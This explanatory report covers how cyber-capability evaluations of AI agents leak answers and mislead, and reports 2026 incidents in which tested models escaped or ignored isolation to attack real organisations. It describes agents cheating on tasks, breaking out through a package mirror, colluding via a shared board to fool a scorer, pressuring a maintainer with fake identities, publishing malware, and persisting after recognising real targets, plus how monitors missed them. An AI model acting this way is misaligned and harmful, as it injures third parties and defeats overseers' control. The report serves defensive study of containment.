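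This design depends on the answers staying secret. The paper links to a public repository for the benchmark's code and data. If the repository includes the experts' answers, anyone who repeats the test with web access will have to block the site. The design also doesn't suit a benchmark of published vulnerabilities such as CyberGym, because the fixes are already online.

In CAISI's logs, agents mostly used the internet to install packages, and on security tasks they sometimes read documentation or used FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but allows package installation and a short list of websites in its cyber tests. The cyber policy seems reasonable for puzzles whose answers aren't in any package. But when a task involves a known flaw in an open-source library, an agent could get the fix by installing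 a newer version of the library, as o3 did on SWE-bench Verified.

### Reading the transcripts

An evaluator can't foresee every leak, but reading the transcripts afterwards can reveal that an agent opened a forgotten answer file or downloaded a patch. This is difficult because there is so much to read. The experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues produced about 168,000 messages.

Most reviewers use a language model to read the transcripts first and have people check what it flags. CAISI deliberately began with criteria that were too broad, such as flagging every internet search, and narrowed them after seeing the false alarms. It also combines the verdicts of several models and gives them the intended solution. In a capture-the-flag task, reading a file that contains the flag may be either cheating or the correct last step, and it is often impossible to tell which without the intended solution.

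Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious text, such as the name of a competition in a web search or a command that looks for files called "flag". When the program and the model gave different results, the model reviewed the case again, and a person settled any case that was still unresolved.

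Searching for suspicious text doesn't work well by itself. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unsupported solutions by checking for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag, but their detector flagged 29.0% of the unsupported solutions and 28.2% of the genuine ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

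They got better results when they reconstructed the whole run and checked whether the model had attacked the target before it obtained the flag. By this measure, between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, followed a demonstrated attack. The rest include flags that the model worked out in its reasoning or that the task left exposed, so not all of them were cheating. Security researchers who judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the method's verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of those where the method had found no attack. Counting only the flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by about a fifth and changed the models' ranking.

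Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions AISI classed as cheating. Reviewers therefore have to go by what the agent did, so they can miss an answer it remembered.

Publishing the transcripts lets other people look for leaks that the evaluator missed. The SWE-bench team posts the logs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could read fixes in the change history, they could check how much this had affected earlier scores. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run it offline. The benchmark's instructions didn't specify which setup to use.

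## What an offline result says about real attacks

Even if the evaluator has closed off every shortcut, an offline score only measures what a model did on a test machine. Real attacks take place under different conditions, some of which help the attacker and some of which hinder them, so the score may understate or overstate the danger.

### Why a score can be too low

Unlike an offline agent, a real attacker can look things up. Someone attacking a video decoder might read the video format's specification, download a specialised tool or study an article about a similar flaw. In the CTFusion study, web search nearly doubled an agent's capture-the-flag score, although part of the increase came from published solutions.

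A skilled attacker can also guide the model. In Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 4.6 almost never developed an exploit by itself. But Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside security company guided Opus 4.6 to exploit a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw with no guidance. A test that allows no human help measures what a model can do alone, which may be much less than what it can do with an expert's help.

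Budgets have a similar effect. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with outside testers before release and summarised their results in the model's system card, a company's report on its tests of a new model. The testers found that the model was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could use. An attacker who cares enough about a target can set a higher limit.

### Why it can be too high

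The agent in these tests has the source code, which an outsider attacking a proprietary program usually lacks. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, reflect this difference by letting anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocking searches of compiled programs. Anthropic says that searching source code is mostly defenders' work, while searching compiled programs is more useful to attackers. On this view, a high score on source code is partly good news, because maintainers can use the same skill.

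There are two reasons to be careful with that argument. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as maintainers can. And a strong model may not need the source code, at least when it has patches for known flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview worked from 21 Windows kernel patches, without the kernel's source code, and built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) adds that the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, and that such work used to take weeks.

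The target's defences also matter. Carlini and colleagues found several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer. But after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview still had no working remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defence. Counting flaws would therefore have overestimated the remote danger. When the model started from an ordinary account on the same machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

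The FreeBSD flaw shows the opposite mistake. A standard defence against this type of memory error seemed, from the source code, to make the flaw impossible to exploit. The model's working exploit was the only reason Carlini and colleagues learned that the defence didn't cover that code.

Nobody defends the program in a source-code test. The agent can crash it thousands of times without anyone noticing, whereas a company might see the first few crashes and block the attacker. Tests on whole simulated networks often leave out defenders too. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one such test, an attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 10 hours or more. But the simulated networks had outdated software, reused passwords, no active defences and little monitoring, so Anthropic's system card limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security.

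### The Firefox 147 test

The effect of missing defences is clearest in Anthropic's test on Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in the browser, and Anthropic tested whether it could also exploit them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the first version of the test in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*. The exploit had to read a secret file and copy its contents to another file, which JavaScript running in the test program should never be able to do. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in about 350 attempts, with various hints about where to look.

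Anthropic then turned this into a fixed test of 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes. A model gets full marks for a working exploit and half marks for partial control, which means it can steer the crash but can't yet run its own code. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Working exploits | Partial control only |
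|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first version of the test | About 350 | 2 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 250 | 181 (72%) | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 250 | 131 (52%) | 87 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 250 | 221 (88%) | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 250 | 245 (98%) | Not reported |

These models attacked SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, rather than the complete browser. The engine ran inside a test program that imitates the process in which Firefox runs a web page's code. In the real browser, that process has its own sandbox, which restricts what the process can do to the rest of the computer. Anthropic removed this sandbox for the test, along with "other defense-in-depth mitigations" that it doesn't list.

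An attacker who took over a page's process in the real Firefox would therefore still need a way out of the browser's sandbox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists several flaws that provide one to an attacker who has already taken over the page's process through another flaw. The 181 exploits cover only the part of a complete attack that happens inside the page's process.

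Separate evidence suggests that Mythos Preview can help with complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes, with all defences switched on. Elsewhere, they say they worked with the model to extend some of its browser exploits. Outsiders couldn't check these individual cases at the time, and the cases don't show how often the model would succeed against a fully defended browser.

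Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, even when the instructions told the model to start from a different crash. Across the test and a variant without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The gap between the models looks much smaller when measured by distinct flaws than by successful attempts. The number of flaws may matter more, because an attacker can reuse an exploit once it works. The success rate mainly affects how much the attacker spends to get the first working exploit.

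Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better when Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised these flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly. Changing which flaws are included can therefore raise or lower a score even if the model's ability stays the same.

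Some of the rise to 98% in the newest results could come from memorization. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues published a detailed account of one of Opus 4.6's exploits, and the training data for later models may include it.

Evaluators can restore many of the missing defences without connecting anything to the internet. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench keeps the defences of Chrome's V8 sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview ran its own code in V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. Mythos 5.1 did so in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%, compared with 98% on Firefox. The two tests use different software and starting material, so the defences may not explain the whole gap. ExploitGym can run with defences on or off, but they are off by default, which makes its scores harder to apply to real systems.

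A model that gets full marks on ExploitBench has taken control of only one browser tab. Testing an attack on the whole computer would require including the rest of the browser and the operating system, all of which can run on an offline machine.

### AISI's case for leaving the internet on

Some tests are harder to make realistic offline. AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where an agent has to break into a series of machines to reach a goal such as protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute allowed internet access on these ranges because the agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions of a capable human attacker, who can use the open internet. AISI also switched off the companies' cyber classifiers.

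In July 2026, AISI compared an existing range with a new one. It tested seven models over 122 runs, using virtual machines to separate the agents from the institute's other systems. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

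AISI's review found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but it says that several came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

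This test used a simulated network, not source code, and no agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI as intended, but not anyone else, because AISI had deliberately left the route to the outside open.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, about 21%. That isn't a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, partly because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and messages that an earlier one had left on GitHub. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still took unsanctioned action.

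AISI is also unsure when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were acting on real people. Its follow-up analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October 2026, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. It treats the episode as a failure of alignment, meaning the model acted against its operators' intentions. The incident report had also placed some of the responsibility on AISI's own test design choices.

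The incident complicates the argument from realism. A real attacker might well deceive a maintainer, so in that respect the open connection made the test more realistic than AISI had intended. But no evaluator can let an agent finish such an attack on a real person. And if the attack had worked, AISI would have learned little about the agent's ability to break into the simulated network, which it wanted to measure.

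The case for an open connection is even weaker for most source-code tests. A video decoder, its build tools and its test files all fit on one machine, and the agent doesn't need to contact anybody to search the code. Working offline mainly limits what the agent can read and which tools it can choose.

### Options between offline and online

An evaluator can restore much of the reading material with stored web pages. For the invented photo library, these might include the file format specification, the compiler and debugger manuals, and published research on memory flaws. The agent can then consult them as an attacker would, but it can't send anything out.

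An evaluator who saves web pages for the model to search offline has to guess which ones will be useful. A human researcher might follow a reference from one article to another and reach an obscure discussion that nobody would have thought to save. If the test uses a known flaw, every page must also date from before the fix became public. A larger collection makes the search more realistic but is harder to check for answers.

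A limited connection, such as a package mirror or an allowlist, gives the agent more tools to choose from, though still fewer than an attacker has. It also brings back the risks of proxies and newer package versions described earlier. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges.

If the task involves dealing with other systems or people, the evaluator can build **simulated services**, such as an imitation code-sharing site with made-up projects and maintainers. The agent can publish code or send messages without affecting anyone. AISI took this approach in September 2026, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install.)

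How realistic a simulation is depends on what it imitates. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out digital money on a blockchain, follow fixed rules, so a simulated contract can behave very much like the original. Cheng and colleagues had models attack smart contracts in a local simulation, using 12 flaws that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took about $35 million in simulated funds.

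A maintainer is much harder to imitate. In AISI's incident, the attack failed because a real person was suspicious. The model would look more dangerous if a simulated maintainer approved everything, and harmless if the maintainer rejected everything.

The model may also notice that the service is fake. Anthropic rebuilt parts of several real incidents as simulations, including one in which a model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of that simulation. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the results to predict what the models would do on the real internet.

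### Which claims a score supports

An offline score best supports a narrow claim about ability. Mythos 5.1's 245 exploits leave little doubt that it can take control of SpiderMonkey when it is given these crashes and there is no process sandbox. They also support the claim that it does this more reliably than Opus 5, which had the same material and number of attempts.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system within its text limit, but this doesn't show that it would fail with a higher limit or an expert's help. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can't do something has to try much harder to make it succeed, and should report what they tried.

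Claims about harm need evidence from later stages of an attack. To say that a model endangers Firefox users, an evaluator would need to test it against the complete browser with its normal defences. A claim about company networks would require testing the model on a network with monitoring and people who respond to alarms.

An offline score also can't show how a model would behave online. The agents in AISI's test couldn't have taken any of the 19 actions offline, and the institute might then have concluded that they followed the rules.

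## How isolation has failed to contain models

An offline test prevents such actions only if the machine is offline. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. The isolation had failed in two ways. In tests built by Irregular, an internet connection was open by mistake. In OpenAI's own run of the ExploitGym benchmark, the models broke through the isolation.

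AISI's incident in July was different again, because the institute had opened the connection deliberately.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs, three models and the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the machines were connected to the internet. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

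All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks, not searches of source code. The instructions described a fictional scenario and told Claude to break into another machine on the network and retrieve the flag. An agent looking for flaws in a video decoder has no such reason to attack another machine, so the same mistake would probably do less harm. The agent could still look up published answers, however.

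Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack someone, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the reviewed runs had one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that figure has the same limitation.

### How the models interpreted real systems

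Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A model that believes this has to conclude that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. A realistic company website is consistent with the prompt, because test designers often include realistic details.

The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says that, in the scenario it describes, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both accounts can be true, since instructions can say where a target is without forbidding the model to look elsewhere. The missing limit mattered most when Claude had trouble reaching the intended target, as it did in two of the three incidents.

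Claude Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs it attacked the real company. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm it found. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

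Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet wasn't real. It didn't recognise the issuers of the genuine security certificates it saw, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed that they were staged too.

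An internal research model, the newest of the three, failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario with different clues. An unrelated cloud account is fairly good evidence that a target is real, while an unfamiliar certificate could point either way. The four Opus 4.7 runs all used the same scenario, so they provide less evidence than four separate incidents would.

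### The same mistake at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Several AI companies use Irregular to test their models, so one mistake affected all of them. Irregular says the later disclosures have the same underlying problem as Anthropic's. It had designed a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. It made up the company's name without realising that a little-known real website used it. The shared name led Opus 4.7 to attack the wrong company. Anthropic's other two incidents came from different scenarios, but the internet connection was open in those as well.

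OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August. Its models had also been told they had no internet access, and one mistook a real website for part of the simulation and exploited it. Irregular's audit was still under way but had found no effect beyond that site's data.

Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026) that same week. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who says the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems.

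Google's case, in which Gemini broke into the systems of three companies, dated from May but became public last. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Irregular told Google in late July, and Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the event because the model did no damage and stopped each time it identified the target as real. Outside observers objected that breaking into three companies was a serious containment failure, whatever the model did next. Google declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't easily check when the model stopped.

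ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Claude, which it says carried on after realising it was inside real companies. That is true of Opus 4.7 but not of Anthropic's research model. The article also notes that Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

### OpenAI's breached boundary

ExploitGym is much closer to source-code testing than Irregular's exercises were. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release.

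The sandboxes had no direct internet access. OpenAI said in its disclosure of the breach that it had permitted network access only to a package mirror on its own servers that fetched software on demand. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the mirror and used it to reach the internet. Some also took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, so host isolation failed as well as network isolation.

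Many sandboxes shared the package service, and agents that should have been isolated from one another used it to exchange messages. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares the package service to email or shared documents. Green argues that personal AI agents linked by such tools would provide the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. They also used accounts on four other services and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Modal's technology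 chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the platform itself was not compromised.

Agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

### The alerts before the breach

OpenAI had several earlier signs that the package service was vulnerable.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
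| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed disallowed internet access at around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the service | No response that day |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After a second alert, staff found the intrusion and took the service offline |
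| 6–7 July | Tried the rebuilt service | Brought the service back with fixes and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Began an investigation after a third alert |
| 20 July | Were still running when the investigation began | Linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and stopped ExploitGym |

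The staff who handled the alert on 27 June largely understood what was happening. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get further into the network. They still decided there was no need to stop the run.

By 5 July the evidence was stronger, because responders could see that someone had administrator control of the service. OpenAI blocked the vulnerabilities it knew about, removed a shared password from new runs and reported a flaw to the service's developer. But the sandboxes could still reach the rebuilt service, a large program with other flaws, and the agents found another way through it about a day after testing resumed.

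Activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruder on its own, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised some of them as stolen. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

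### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's first account described models that were "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) differs somewhat on the motive, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

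OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some quickly worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task without exploiting the intended flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

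As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. If so, agents broke into a real company largely to get around a check that didn't exist, and could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

The inquiry has important limits. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says it mentioned any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

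### Why flaw-finding tests put pressure on their own isolation

An agent in one of these tests is told to find flaws and has hours to do it, often with a compiler and a debugger. The sandbox is also software, so the agent can use the same time and tools to look for flaws in it. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if its code hasn't changed.

OpenAI says the July models found new ways into real systems without access to source code, so keeping the sandbox's source code secret is not a reliable defence. Capable models have also broken out of standard sandboxes in dedicated tests. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) reports one tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough.

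The agent also needs a reason to turn from the target to the sandbox, and a task it can't complete may provide one. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Some of these are probably impossible, because not every vulnerability can be turned into an exploit. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

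Isolation can make a task impossible. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise it couldn't do, because the exercise depended on files stored online and the agent had no internet access. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried to get out through the package service and failed.

A source-code test can go wrong in the same way. If the evaluator forgot to copy a library that the program needs, the agent can't build the program and has a reason to look for a network connection. An agent searching for zero-days can also get stuck, because the program may contain no flaw that it can find. Anthropic's test from spring 2026 let the model finish by reporting that it had found nothing. That option probably gives an agent less reason to look for a way out, but it doesn't help if the agent won't stop until it finds a flaw.

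The type of isolation determines what such an agent can attack. The machine described earlier for the invented photo library has no network card or package service, so an agent on it has fewer targets than OpenAI's agents had. The agent could still look for a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the program that reads its output.

### Engineering failure or model behaviour

People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) separates the cases by technical cause: configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic, and an exploited vulnerability at OpenAI. This distinction is useful for repairing the systems, but it doesn't settle whether the models behaved acceptably.

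Irregular treats its cases as ordinary engineering failures. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it stressed that there had been no "sandbox escape". It also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's abilities or behaviour, because the real website had such poor security that most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about ability but a weak one about behaviour, because how easy the website was to attack has no bearing on whether a model should have attacked it.

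Anthropic makes a better case that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the scaffold). The prompt had given the models a false belief, they were doing what the task asked, and none tried to escape or pursued its own goal. This seems right for the early part of each run, since a person given the same instructions might well have assumed that the first website was part of the exercise.

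The defence is weaker for what happened later. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was inside a real system, and kept going. Mythos 5 identified the danger, then accepted poor evidence that there wasn't one. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to were "short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The research model had the same false prompt and open connection but stopped, so the configuration error didn't fully determine the outcome.

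OpenAI's breach is harder to blame on engineering alone. No open connection misled the agents about where they were, and METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned, and this description of its own model is more credible because it is damaging to the company.

OpenAI also made ordinary mistakes. It gave many sandboxes the same password for the package service, set tasks that may have been impossible, and let the test continue after the first alert. One of the machines that agents took over on 19 July had a publicly known kernel flaw. If OpenAI had avoided enough of these mistakes, the same agents might have cheated only inside the sandbox, without harming anyone.

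OpenAI also points out that the test conditions were unusual. When it later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffold that its coding product, Codex, uses for customers, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its level under the plainer test prompts. These preliminary experiments, which OpenAI ran itself, suggest that better instructions would have helped a great deal, but they don't suggest that the tendency had disappeared.

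Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the joint inquiry, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The main model involved was the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. This could mean that its training made it more dangerous, but each model's share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running.

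OpenAI's review of that training makes the two explanations difficult to separate. Some exercises had broken tools or missing files, and agents were sometimes rewarded for getting around the problem by tampering with their surroundings. These faults helped teach the model the behaviour it later used to get past the sandbox. In one run, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on.

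On this evidence, the open connection was the main cause of the Irregular cases, and how far each intrusion went depended on the models' judgement. In the ExploitGym breach, the models' behaviour was at least as much to blame as the package service. It is uncertain how much of that behaviour came from training, partly because METR's inquiry covered little from before 7 July. METR has since called for independent investigations, which according to The Decoder would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would address the cause.

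## Checking, monitoring and stopping a run

Each run in which Claude broke into a real company involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, and nobody stepped in during any of them. Two documents published afterwards contain most of the procedure that could have prevented or shortened these runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on 31 August. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), followed on 16 October.

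### Before the run

From inside the test machine, the evaluator tries every route out: public websites, address lookups, the internal network, any package service, and the machines running other attempts. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. This check would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests. At OpenAI, it would have found only the package service, which OpenAI had permitted. A connection test can't reveal an exploitable flaw in a permitted service.

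Anthropic recommends having the model test its own sandbox for flaws. The model first checks the configuration for mistakes and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is told to stop and report if it gets out. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI for such tests only where an agent that strays couldn't harm critical systems.

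A short trial of the sandbox can miss a rare weakness. If an escape attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 100 trial attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing the weakness, but an evaluation with thousands of runs could trigger it. Anthropic therefore suggests testing the sandbox at length before the evaluation begins.

The evaluator also looks up every invented name. This check would have revealed that Irregular's made-up company shared its name with a real website. Domain names ending in .test or .example are safe because internet standards reserve them, so nobody can register them. Package names need a different check because a model may be able to publish under an unused one. Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions to install a Python package that Anthropic says didn't exist. It then turned to PyPI, where the name was free and the model could publish malware under it.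 A source-code test rarely involves a fictional company, but the program's own scripts and test files may contain real addresses.

Any password or access key in the machine should work for only one attempt and give access to nothing outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a password for the package service. Anthropic tells its partners to keep the model's API keys, which programs use to call the model, outside the test environment. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. These measures don't stop an agent from acquiring new credentials, as Mythos 5 did from a computer that had installed its package.

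The prompt should specify which systems the agent may access and what it may do to them. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim helped mislead the models in Irregular's tests.

Anthropic tested how much such information matters by rerunning its models from points in the middle of the incidents. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous that it was on the real internet. Written limits would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. A model can also ignore such limits, and OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

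An agent is more likely to look outside its task if the task is impossible, so Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution. Nobody can confirm this for a zero-day search, so it is important that the agent can give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when it found that the target was no longer reachable, and tried seven more times later in the run. The task continued, and the model broke into other organisations' systems.

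Finally, the evaluator names someone who can stop the run without asking anyone else. OpenAI's on-call staff let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular events, automating the response where possible, and holding drills. A written rule such as "any contact with the research network ends the run" would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call, though it would not cover an event nobody had imagined.

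### During the run

The host, or another machine the agent can't reach, should record the network traffic, because an agent that becomes root inside its own machine can alter the logs there. In a source-code test with no network card, the record should be empty, so even one entry is cause for alarm. If the evaluator has allowed a package service, the record will contain thousands of legitimate requests, and messages between agents can go unnoticed among them. The host's record also won't include web searches that the AI company runs on its own servers, so the evaluator has to check the scaffold's log as well.

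A person or an automated monitor also has to follow the agent's work as it happens. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it built them in response to those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of escape.

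Tests of two monitors that Anthropic had designed for other purposes are more informative. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks each action in advance and blocks dangerous ones. The offline monitor checks transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably too few to raise an alert |
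| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the run, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. But removing the reasoning would have made the research model's run harder to catch, because little else in that transcript showed that anyone had been harmed. An evaluator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and stop the run if either raises an alert.

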